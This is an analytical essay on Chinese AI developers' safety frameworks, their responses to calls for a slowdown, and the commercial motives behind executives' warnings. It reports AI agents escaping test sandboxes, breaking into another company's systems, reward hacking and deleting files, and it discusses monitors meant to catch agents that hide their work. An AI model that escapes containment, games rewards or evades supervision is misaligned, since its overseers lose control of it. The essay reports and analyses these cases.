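Zhipu deserves some credit for being the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. The reviewers found it more open than its Chinese peers and found some safety research built into its products. They also praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. In September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Zhipu was releasing a newer model, GLM-5.3, in stages. A staged release gives a company time to find problems before everyone has the model. If Zhipu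 has red lines for deciding when to move to the next stage, a published framework would let outsiders see them.

One explanation for the missing documents is that Chinese companies leave safety to the state. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations at that July's conference in Shanghai, reports that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers made a similar complaint, calling complete deference to the government "complete passivity". Such deference might be enough if Chinese law covered the same risks as the Seoul commitments, but Chinese regulators concentrate on the content AI systems produce and how the systems affect users. According to SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, no binding rule requires a developer to assess a model's risks because of how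 capable it is.

Several people at the conference gave the Asia Society another explanation, which was that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. This could well be true of the tests, since running a capable model through thousands of trials takes a lot of computing power. But it doesn't explain the missing frameworks, because a company needs hardly any computing power to write down what it would consider too dangerous. Zhipu could also have drawn on the detailed framework for managing the risks of advanced AI that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025, along with an analysis of the risks from various Chinese and foreign models.

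The December 2024 commitments are harder to check. A company could attack its own models to find severe threats, as it promised, and never tell anyone. The promise to be open about what models can and can't do is easier to check. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that researchers found published safety results for only 31 of the models, and for only nine of those by the day of release.

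But the headline percentage is easy to misread. Arab48 explains that the researchers didn't apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a company that tested its flagship thoroughly and released it in ten sizes would score 10 percent. Many of the models also came out before December 2024, when most of these companies had promised nothing. The count excluded general statements that a company tests its models, such as DeepSeek's, and SemiAnalysis warned that a missing result doesn't prove the company ran no test.

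A more damaging finding from the same study is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous abilities in computer attacks, biology and loss of control. The number of versions can't explain this, because one full set of results for one flagship would have made the finding false.

Outside testers fill only part of the gap. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank that announced the December commitments, tested 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models. Most of the reported results don't identify the model, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The tests may help the companies and the government, but a customer can't use them to choose between Alibaba and Zhipu. In a report that November, the academy ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according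 to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Companies that follow the academy's priorities would have little reason to test for it first.

Concordia AI, which released its *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* report in July 2026, also evaluates advanced models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it said that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Progress on misuse would be expected if companies respond mainly to regulators who worry about harmful content.

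Companies have disclosed some information in technical papers that their safety pledges haven't led them to release. According to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Chinese laboratories have described agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing a security incident in another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Perhaps no Chinese agent has done so, but outsiders might not hear about it if one had, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

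### How foreign signatories compare

Zhipu and the French developer Mistral have both broken their Seoul promises, since neither had published a framework by June 2026. Of the seven signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index, the five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had all published one. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure to compare with its 3.6 percent, so its count can't show how far apart the two countries are on test results.

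Zhipu hasn't published a framework, but publishing one doesn't make a company safe. xAI published one and still received an F overall, and no company in the index scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a red line.

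But the American companies had published their earlier text, so critics could compare it with the new one and see the retreat. Zhipu has no published framework, so its customers can't tell whether Zhang Peng has kept to everything he had in mind when the company signed at Seoul or has quietly given it up.

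## Whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to need slowing down

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both weakened their pledges to pause, but in September their chief executives called for the leading companies to slow down. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Elon Musk of xAI replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). The call came after OpenAI's agents escaped a security test in July and broke into Hugging Face. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that researchers at Anthropic had also warned that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction.

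Amodei wanted the slowdown to become global, which he admitted would be much harder and would need China's cooperation. But in the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He expected these restrictions to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026).

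### Eric Xu on risks that Chinese developers can't feel

At Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on September 17, Eric Xu said American companies have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know" how advanced their models are. He said they may therefore perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He thought Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, and added that the industry should balance developing AI with managing its risks. The Standard, which carried the Reuters report, noted that Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced AI.

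Xu hedged nearly every step of the argument. The New York Post gave a stronger version, in which Chinese researchers "must" increase their speed (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

It is unclear what Xu meant by being unable to perceive a risk, but neither of two possible readings is by itself a reason to speed up. Chinese models may still be too weak to be dangerous in this way, in which case building stronger ones would create the danger. Or the danger may already exist and Chinese developers haven't noticed it, in which case they need more tests, and a race would take computing power and staff away from testing.

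A better argument for Xu's conclusion is that safety research needs the models that pose the problem. To test whether a supervising model can catch an agent that hides its work, a laboratory needs an agent that is able to do so, since a supervisor that catches every trick of a weak agent may miss most of a strong one's. If Chinese laboratories never build such agents, they will have to rely on safeguards that they can't test properly, and they may still face attacks by stronger foreign models.

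Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, agrees with Xu's premise. Stan reported that she told the Wall Street Journal that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because AI is advancing faster there.

This is a good reason to build strong models for research, but a weaker one for selling them or publishing their weights. A company can study a dangerous agent in a closed laboratory and delete it afterwards. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can't get the copies back if it discovers a risk after release. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a more serious problem for Xu's advice than it would be if he were advising OpenAI.

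Developers can also learn from other companies' accidents before having their own, as airlines do when they read reports on each other's crashes. A Chinese developer can check its own agents for the behaviors that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's.

Xu could fairly reply that American companies publish only part of what they know, and that no one can tell from a report whether Huawei's safeguards would have worked. But in the week he spoke, OpenAI promised to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Chinese models are also good enough to help investigate such behaviour. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

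A bigger weakness is that Xu didn't say how advanced a model must be before its developer should be more careful. If American laboratories keep improving, Chinese ones may stay behind for years and could keep saying they haven't reached the dangerous level. If they wait for an accident of their own, they will become careful only after somebody has been harmed. Xu could solve this by setting a red line in advance, as the Seoul commitments ask companies to do. The line might be an agent's ability to work for days without supervision.

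At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, rejected a slowdown but said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). If Xue is right, companies would have to take care before a model reaches those limits, which is harder to do while speeding up.

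Huawei itself is planning for risks it can't have experienced yet. It forecasts as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035, roughly a hundred for each person alive, and has already named agent security and privacy as crucial technologies. In May 2026, Chinese regulators also listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents.

### Zhou Hongyi on accelerating while calling for brakes

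Zhou Hongyi of 360 thinks the danger is real but exaggerated. In his October interview with TMTPost, he said that American companies are all stepping on the accelerator while shouting for the brakes.

According to Zhou, American companies responded when Chinese open-source models overtook theirs in use. They first talked about recursive self-improvement, then released new models, and then claimed that the age of AGI had arrived. He said they cited programming as proof last year and cite hacking this year. He joked that a company is now embarrassed to claim AGI unless one of its models has escaped control.

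He sees two further aims behind the calls for regulation. One is to set conditions that latecomers can't meet, much as countries with nuclear weapons are eager to stop others from getting them. The other is to persuade Washington to tighten its sanctions on China and so slow Chinese open-source development. He adds that Americans disagree among themselves, and that Donald Trump and the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker that sells to everyone, oppose the calls.

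Zhou also criticised Chinese sceptics. Some call AI safety "Star Wars 2.0", after the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, and think the United States wants to trick China into holding back. Others think American companies have spent more than they can earn and need a scapegoat. Zhou called the first view reasonable but one-sided. He said Chinese people have to use news reports, papers and their own experiments to work out how much of the American stories is true.

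That remark also serves as a reply to Xu. Zhou has no access to OpenAI's best models, but he has read about them and tested weaker agents, and he thinks he has learned enough to worry.

His suspicion that this was publicity has some basis, because a model that can hack sounds impressive. But it is hard to see how Hugging Face gained from being hacked, and outside investigators confirmed what had happened. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also mentioned existential dangers to investors in the prospectus for its share offering. A prospectus is an odd place to boast about such dangers, but companies also list risks there to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is only weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere.

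The companies may no longer be accelerating. In September the Wall Street Journal noted that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. Kanchwala reported that by early December both Amodei and Altman had said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and that Altman had said this put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. If that is true, Zhou's image of the accelerator is less fair now than when he used it. But outsiders mostly have to take the two men's word for how much they slowed.

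### The charge that a slowdown protects American leaders

Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, went further than Zhou and argued on September 18 that the real motive was to keep control of the market. It pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a share offering, at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Anthropic had also promised Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion over ten years. OpenAI, which endorsed the slowdown, had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

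The newspaper also quoted Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that safety tests and audits would slow competitors more than the leaders. Rules that cost every company about the same often have this effect. A ten-million-dollar test is a small expense for a company worth two trillion dollars, but it could put a start-up out of business. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made a similar complaint, calling the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation to protect themselves.

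The charge fits a slowdown less well than it fits audits, because slowing the companies in front should help those behind. Suppose the best American laboratory is a year ahead of the best Chinese one. If only the American laboratory halves its pace, the Chinese one catches up in two years. If both halve their pace, the Chinese laboratory needs two years to reach the level the American one has today, and the gap in capability stays the same. A slowdown therefore protects the American lead only if it also binds China or comes with other measures that hold China back.

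Amodei asked for both, so Global Times has a case. The chip controls are its best evidence, since a company worried only about dangerous AI might have offered China something in return for slowing down. Amodei could reply that American companies will dare to slow down only if they have a comfortable lead. He may well be right, but that gives Chinese companies no reason to accept the arrangement.

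A selfish motive wouldn't make the warning false, however. Even if every claim in the Global Times investigation is true, agents like OpenAI's could still be dangerous, and the July incident is evidence about whether they are, whatever Amodei wants.

A second article in the same newspaper, Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, makes the charge harder to test. In it, Chinese experts argue that the Americans who want to slow down and the Americans who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China. They may be right, but if both supporting and opposing a slowdown count as signs of that aim, knowing the aim doesn't help anyone judge whether a slowdown would be a good idea.

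### Replies from other companies

Most of the other replies that reporters collected came from engineers and researchers. Zhang Xuanming of Alibaba's Qwen team wrote on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay, that a pause is workable for people who already have resources but not for those still building their careers. He feared that a general pause would close the frontier before newcomers could compete. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who formerly led the Qwen models, complained that Americans told him to slow down just when he was trying to accelerate. According to Exame, Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why the same people always get to set the game and change its rules.

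An engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models gave a different reason. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which cited Nikkei Asia, he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His worry is about who will own AI, and it would be reasonable even if Amodei were right about the danger.

The others mostly object that a slowdown would be unfair. Companies that started late have a good complaint if they must slow down as much as the leaders, who have already benefited from years without limits. But that unfairness doesn't make AI less dangerous. It is a reason for a slowdown that starts with the leaders, which none of the replies in Exame's account proposed.

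No current or former employee of a Chinese company in these reports backed a slowdown. Baidu's head, Robin Li, came close to rejecting one in November, when he told the APEC summit that policymakers should minimise risk instead of restricting the technology. Zhang Peng of Zhipu is the closest to an exception. He had signed the call to ban superintelligence a year earlier, but that ban wouldn't slow work on today's models.

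Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute rather than a company, told the Hong Kong forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He also wanted companies to be required to report incidents, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation. His two proposals could conflict if the reports revealed many serious incidents, because that evidence might favour a slower pace than the market does.

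People can reject Amodei's plan and still accept that AI is dangerous. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently, CNA reported. His colleague Gabriel Wagner saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, the Greek news site Enikos reported, citing the Guardian.

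### How far behind Chinese models are

The Chinese answers depend on different assumptions about how far China trails the United States in AI. Xu's argument is strongest if Chinese models are far behind, because their developers may not yet have encountered the danger. The Global Times charge is more plausible if the gap is small, since American companies have little reason to fear a distant competitor. Both can be right only if the gap is small enough to worry Anthropic but large enough that Huawei has not yet encountered the risks.

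In January 2026, two senior figures in Chinese AI said that China was well behind the United States. Tang Jie of Zhipu told a summit in Beijing that new open-source releases might make some people think China had surpassed the United States, but that "the gap may actually be widening". Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic with fundamental breakthroughs in the next three to five years. Bloomberg reported that both men's companies were short of computing power, and Lin said that meeting customer demand alone used most of Alibaba's.

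The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that American computing infrastructure was between 10 and 100 times as large as China's. It also reported that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years.

These statements are fairly credible because they were awkward to make. Zhipu's founder said China may be falling behind in the same week that the company's shares began trading, when he had reason to sound optimistic to new investors. But speakers who blame a shortage of chips may hope to be supplied with more.

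But neither Lin nor Tang measured how far behind Chinese models were. A company could stay two months behind its rival for five years without overtaking it, so Lin's low odds are compatible with a very small gap. Both men also spoke eight months before Xu did.

By July the evidence was more mixed. On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for frontend coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In October Zhou said that Chinese models had at least reached the threshold of the world's top group. He thought the gap in algorithms was narrowing and that computing power was now the obstacle.

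One coding ranking doesn't show that K3 was as capable as Fable 5 in general, and it compares only released models. Xu's remark that only the Americans know how advanced they are is most convincing about unreleased models, because a laboratory with far more computing power may have much better ones it hasn't shown anyone.

Even so, a gap only delays the problem. Suppose agents can carry out a break-in like July's once they reach a fixed level of ability, and American models had reached it by July 2026. Chinese models would reach it in October 2026 if they are three months behind, or in July 2027 if they are a year behind. Speeding up, as Xu suggests, would leave less time to prepare.

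### Risks already found in Chinese models

Chinese models have already shown some of the behaviour that worries Americans. Researchers told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that Kimi K3 got around the limits of the British AI Security Institute's test environment in August 2026. The Korea Times reports that the American company Frontier Security found that K3 had exploited a loophole in a cybersecurity test, which may be the same episode. Escaping a test is much less serious than breaking into another company, but it was how OpenAI's agents began their July attack.

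Chinese developers have noticed similar problems. The Korea Times mentions a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". In October Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. Given this work, the Qwen paper on reward hacking and the laboratories' own descriptions of agents misusing network access, it is hard to believe that Chinese developers can't perceive the risk at all. Xu may have meant that they haven't seen its worst forms, which is more plausible.

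Models that aren't at the frontier can still be misused. NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report that a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents based on DeepSeek, Kimi and an older version of Anthropic's Claude to attack as many as 100 organisations.

Concordia AI's monitoring allows a broader comparison. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It used one group of tests for dangerous knowledge and skills and another for safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests, and it treated a model as riskier if it was capable and poorly protected. The highest risk index in each area rose over the year, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*:

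| Area | Rise in the highest index | One of the results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer attacks | 31% | The top score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 25 to 40 |
| Biological risks | 38% | In one test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
| Chemical risks | 17% | In a similar test, 30% of models did |
| Loss of control | 50% | Only four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30% scored below 50 |

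The percentages describe changes in an index, so a 50 percent rise does not mean that people became 50 percent more likely to lose control of AI in 2025. The loss-of-control index is also the least direct measure of the four. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do or intends to do. But a model can answer honestly in a test and still cheat on a long task.

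The results for individual companies support Xu's position less well. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas, although some were among the most capable. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had early spikes in the risk of computer attacks and of biological and chemical harm, then improved. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. When testers tried 31 ways to bypass the models' safeguards, only GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80.

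So a weaker model can be riskier than a stronger one if its safeguards are worse. The evidence for this is clearest for misuse, which tests measure more directly. Xu's point may still hold for the most extreme kinds of loss of control, which current Chinese models may be too weak to cause.

Concordia found in May 2026 that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced a severalfold rise in risk, but some of that rise might come from changes in method, because it had launched a second version of its monitoring platform on July 19.

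Other Chinese researchers are working on these risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), an update of the Shanghai AI Lab's risk analysis, suggests ways to protect AI systems from attackers and guard against loss of control.

In November DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess one of its models. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and the two agreed the fee in advance so that it wouldn't depend on the findings. DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment appeared on November 26, so SemiAnalysis's count of published safety tests, which ended in September, does not include it.

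DeepSeek was able to commission this work without first catching up with OpenAI, and Huawei or Alibaba could do the same with their current models. But an assessment of one version may not hold for the next, and Chinese developers released 16 models in one month that autumn. If a thorough assessment takes several weeks, testers would soon fall behind. That is a reason to release models more slowly, even if Xu is right that China is well behind the United States.

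## What the speakers stand to gain commercially

Huawei sells the computing equipment that Chinese developers would need if they took Eric Xu's advice to speed up. Zhou Hongyi suspects American companies of playing up their models' escapes for publicity, but he sells protection against such escapes himself. Several of the main speakers propose something that would bring their own companies business:

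| Speaker | What the company sells | Danger he names | What he proposes | Does it match the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Advertising, security systems, agent platforms | Agents that escape control; automated hacking | AI that supervises AI, isolation, limited permissions, human approval | Closely, apart from human approval |
| Robin Li, Baidu | Advertising, cloud computing, AI applications, robotaxis | Stagnation; a bubble if AI doesn't raise profits | Rebuild companies around agents | Closely |
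| Eric Xu, Huawei | AI chips and computing equipment | Risks that Chinese developers can't yet perceive | Faster development, balanced with managing risks | The faster development does |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Cloud computing, AI models, chips | None in the report of his September 2026 speech | Far more machine thinking | Closely, though it isn't a remedy |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | AI systems for companies | Mass unemployment | A tax on AI wealth; a person responsible for every important task | The tax doesn't; the second fits loosely |

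Baidu would gain if companies followed Li's advice, but it also gains from the race between models that he wants the industry to leave. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from AI applications was flat from a year earlier, while revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94 percent. Within that, income from renting out graphics chips nearly tripled, according to ITHome's *百度 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 13.95 亿元，同比扭亏为盈* (2026), in a commentary the site labels as AI-generated. Some customers presumably rent those chips to train models. Li also told companies in May to stop judging AI by the number of tokens it uses, although Baidu sells tokens and its outside customers now use more than twelve times as many as a year ago.

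Xu's advice fits his company's interests better. Zhou, whose company sells doorbells and dashcams but no AI chips, told TMTPost that Chinese developers should train their models on American hardware for now and run them on Chinese chips afterwards. Xu's company, Huawei, sells AI chips, so it would be surprising if it gave the same advice.

### 360's security systems

Of the speakers, Zhou proposes the remedy that most closely matches his own products. TMTPost's introduction to the October interview names two of 360's security systems. Tulongfeng (图龙锋), which TMTPost says people call the Chinese Mythos, searches software for flaws. It reportedly found more than ten thousand in its first three months, including some in Windows and Office that had gone unnoticed for seven or eight years and others in agent software such as OpenClaw, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Yitianzhen (仪天阵)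 is an automated defence system that assumes attackers are already inside the network. 360 wants it to automate network defence the way self-driving automates driving.

If the system found ten thousand flaws, it found nearly four-fifths as many as the whole world did in a typical quarter of the previous year. The annual report of 360's listed company, 三六零 (2026), put the worldwide total for 2025 at an average of 4,283 flaws a month, or about 12,850 a quarter. AI may have changed the work that much, since Zhou says that Mythos multiplied the number of flaws found by a hundred. Or 360 may be counting minor or unconfirmed flaws that the worldwide total leaves out. The number of flaws that Microsoft and the other makers confirmed and repaired would help to settle this, but TMTPost's introduction doesn't give it, or the number of attacks that Yitianzhen has stopped.

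360's claim about Tulongfeng also supports Zhou's warning. If a company that doesn't compete to build the largest models can find ten thousand flaws in three months, a well-funded group of criminals might find a few hundred. But if 360 inflated its count to sell the system, the count also exaggerates the danger.

Zhou ends a three-sentence summary of his approach, reported in TMTPost's introduction, by saying that only another group of AIs can fight an AI that has escaped control. This version of his view suits 360 best. Elsewhere he recommends limits on what agents may access and human approval for critical operations, both of which a company can introduce without buying a second AI.

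### Where 360's money comes from

Security is a fairly small part of 360's business. Its revenue in 2025 was 8.69 billion yuan, most of it from four sources:

| Business | Revenue in 2025 (billion yuan) | Share of total | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet advertising and services | 4.39 | 51% | +5% |
| Value-added services, such as AI subscriptions and games | 1.95 | 22% | +41% |
| Security and other | 1.45 | 17% | +12% |
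| Smart hardware | 0.80 | 9% | −21% |

Zhou stands to gain from frightening people about agents even though five-sixths of the money comes from sources other than security sales, because the advertising depends on the security software. 360 shows its advertisements through free programs such as its antivirus tool, 360安全卫士. People who worry about hackers install the tool, and advertisers pay to reach them. It had 430 million monthly users in 2025, about 95 percent of the market for such tools on personal computers, according to company figures that the broker Bohai Securities (2026) repeats in *AI赋能全业务布局，安全龙头迎成长新拐点*.

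Zhou also needs a new source of growth. Advertisers have been following users from computers to phones, and 360's revenue fell from 11.6 billion yuan in 2020 to 7.9 billion in 2024. The company lost 1.09 billion yuan in 2024. It made 263 million in 2025, but only 35 million excluding one-off items. About three-quarters of its revenue growth in 2025 came from value-added services. The annual report cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that the market for security agents will grow by more than 230 percent a year, to $1.6 billion in 2028. Zhou's warnings give customers a reason to buy such agents.

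He would benefit personally too. He owns 5.35 percent of the company directly, a stake worth about 4.1 billion yuan at the share price Bohai Securities gave in April 2026. He also casts the votes of the largest shareholder, a holding company in liquidation that owns another 47.1 percent.

The alarm of 2026 doesn't seem to have brought 360 much extra revenue so far. Revenue grew by 9 percent in the first half of the year, according to the half-year report of 三六零 (2026). finanzen.at's *360 Security Technology A vermeldete Zahlen zum jüngsten Quartal* (2026) reported that it fell by 3.94 percent in the quarter from July to September, which began with the break-in at Hugging Face and included some of Zhou's strongest warnings. These figures are weak evidence of the alarm's effect, because half of the revenue comes from advertising and large organisations take months to buy a security system.

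### Zhou's warning to his own industry

In June 2026, Zhou predicted that model makers would put traditional cybersecurity companies out of business, TMTPost reported. He compared the industry to chewing gum, which Chinese shoppers used to buy at the till while waiting for change. Sales collapsed when shoppers began paying by phone and no longer had to wait, though no rival brand had done anything. In his view, Anthropic did something similar to security companies. It built Mythos to understand and write code better, but the model could also find flaws in bulk and write the attacks. He said attackers now have the equivalent of drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, while defenders are still firing missiles that cost a hundred thousand or even a million.

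The 360 executive's prediction that "traditional" security companies will be ruined could help 360 commercially, even though it is a security company itself. 360 describes its strategy as "AI + security", so a customer who believed him would have a reason to leave its older rivals for 360. But 360 has chosen not to compete with the companies that he expects to ruin the traditional ones, so shareholders could reasonably ask why it would be spared.

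Zhou gave a partial answer when someone asked whether AI that writes perfect code would put people who look for security flaws out of work. He doubted that the code would be perfect, because AI learns from people, and he expected the amount of code to grow so much that people would have more to check. Many intruders also get in by guessing weak passwords or deceiving staff, and better code can't remove a back door that a manufacturer has built into the hardware. All of this is plausible, and some of it is good for 360's business, although a company can get its employees to choose better passwords without an AI attack system.

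His position on the Chinese Mythos also suits his business. He told the June conference that China must have one, but that only authorised business customers should use it, because open access would let anyone carry out cyberattacks. Yet he told TMTPost in October that open source was "absolutely certain to win". 360's Nano platform runs more than 50 models from 16 Chinese companies, so 360 gains when other companies give their models away, and also when access to systems like its own is restricted. There is a good safety reason to restrict these systems while leaving other models open, since a tool that finds security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. The restriction would be easier to accept if someone other than the seller decided which customers to authorise.

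360 does some of this work for free. Its alliance with 20 Chinese makers of chips, servers, operating systems and databases searches critical infrastructure for flaws. These searches are useful to a power station whatever 360's motives are, but they also help 360 meet customers. Government, finance and telecoms account for more than half of China's spending on network security, and an operator that receives a long list of flaws will want help fixing them.

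### Why a match doesn't prove insincerity

A sincere executive's warnings would often match his products too, and profiting from a warning doesn't make it wrong. Someone who expects hackers to attack everything has a good reason to start a security company, and once he runs it, he sees more attacks than other people do. Zhou says 360 has caught about 60 hacking groups backed by foreign states, and the company says it has alert data from 1.5 billion users' devices.

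A warning that matches an executive's commercial interest is weaker evidence that he believes it, because he would have a reason to give it even if he didn't. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability that he would give the warning if he believed it, divided by the probability that he would give it if he didn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a speaker believes in a danger. Because warning about the danger helps sell his product, the speaker would do it with probability 0.9 if he believed in it and 0.8 if he didn't. The warning is only 1.125 times as likely if he believes in the danger, so it raises the listener's confidence to only about 53 percent. Now suppose the speaker instead says something that hurts his sales, which he would do with probability 0.2 if he believed it and 0.02 if he didn't.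 That statement is 10 times as likely if he believes it, so the listener's confidence rises from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

An executive who repeats a convenient warning has the same product to sell each time, so someone who has heard Zhou warn about agents once learns little about his sincerity from the next nine interviews. If ten such warnings were independent pieces of evidence, they would together raise the listener's confidence in the speaker's sincerity to about 76 percent.

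The same reasoning applies to optimism and silence. Eddie Wu would probably leave the dangers out of a speech launching a chip whether or not they worried him, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thinks. The test also only shows whether a speaker means what he says. Jack Ma may well have been sincere when he told Elon Musk that computers could never surpass human intelligence, but his sincerity didn't make the argument any better.

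### Statements against the speaker's interest

Zhou has admitted a problem with one of his own products. On March 14, 2026, 360 launched a "safe lobster", an agent with the same core as OpenClaw that runs in an isolated virtual space. The company listed the product in its annual report in April. In June, Zhou said that 360 had spent half a year trying to stop this kind of agent from deleting files and damaging machines, but couldn't solve the basic problem, which is that an agent given only a goal and left to decide how to reach it will do things nobody can predict. By October, he was saying that keeping OpenClaw inside a company was more dangerous than catching a computer virus.

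The admission supports Zhou's broader view, because 360 had sold the lobster as safe in March and had every reason to want it to work. But by June the company was promoting a more controllable agent, Nano Work, and the admission would make people who believed it more likely to buy the replacement. The lobster's token use was another reason to drop it. Zhou said that checking the weather could use more than ten million tokens and that making a set of slides took a hundred million. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 therefore seems fairer than 10, and would raise a probability of 50 percent to 67 or 75 percent.

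He sells protection from AI, but in October he said that a loss of control today would probably not be very serious. The statement promoted no replacement product and could hurt his sales. This is a good reason to believe that he isn't simply saying whatever sells, and it makes his claim that the underlying problem is real somewhat more credible.

The tax Lee proposed would cost the AI industry money, including 01.AI if it became very profitable, but he loses little by suggesting it unless a government takes it up. Li's admission that AI hadn't raised most companies' earnings is less awkward than it looks, because he said the reason was that they hadn't reorganised themselves around agents, which Baidu sells.

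### What companies tell investors

Executives have to be more careful with investors than with a conference audience. 360's directors guarantee that its reports contain no false records, misleading statements or major omissions, and they accept legal liability for the reports' contents. Zhou's remarks on stage are therefore worth comparing with his company's filings.

The annual report, published in April 2026, presents AI mainly as a fast-growing industry that the state supports and 360 sells to. The threats it discusses are that attackers use AI to find flaws and write code, and that AI systems themselves have many flaws to attack. It cites a 2025 exercise in which testers found 281 flaws in Chinese AI models and related systems, more than 60 percent of them specific to large models. Security companies have always dealt with dangers like these, which are easier to present to shareholders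 than the claim that AI is a new species. The report's overview of the business doesn't mention agents that escape their operators' control, although Zhou had warned the public about OpenClaw a month earlier.

On August 18, the day after Zhou commented that agents were ten times as risky as models, his board approved the half-year report. The company ticked "not applicable" in the summary's box for important changes in the business and events during the half-year likely to have a major effect in future. This is hard to reconcile with the view that model makers are about to wipe out traditional security companies, unless Zhou is confident that 360 isn't one. But the box is on a standard form, and the July incident fell outside the period it covers, so this counts only slightly against him.

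Hong Kong's rules on listing documents give the makers of large models a similar reason to be careful. Zhipu and MiniMax together raised more than $1 billion there in January 2026, Bloomberg reported. Directors can be liable for what a prospectus leaves out, so their lawyers prefer to include every risk they can think of. A paragraph about misuse or new regulation is poor evidence that the directors worry about either, because it would be almost as likely to appear if they didn't. The same applies to the existential dangers in Anthropic's prospectus.

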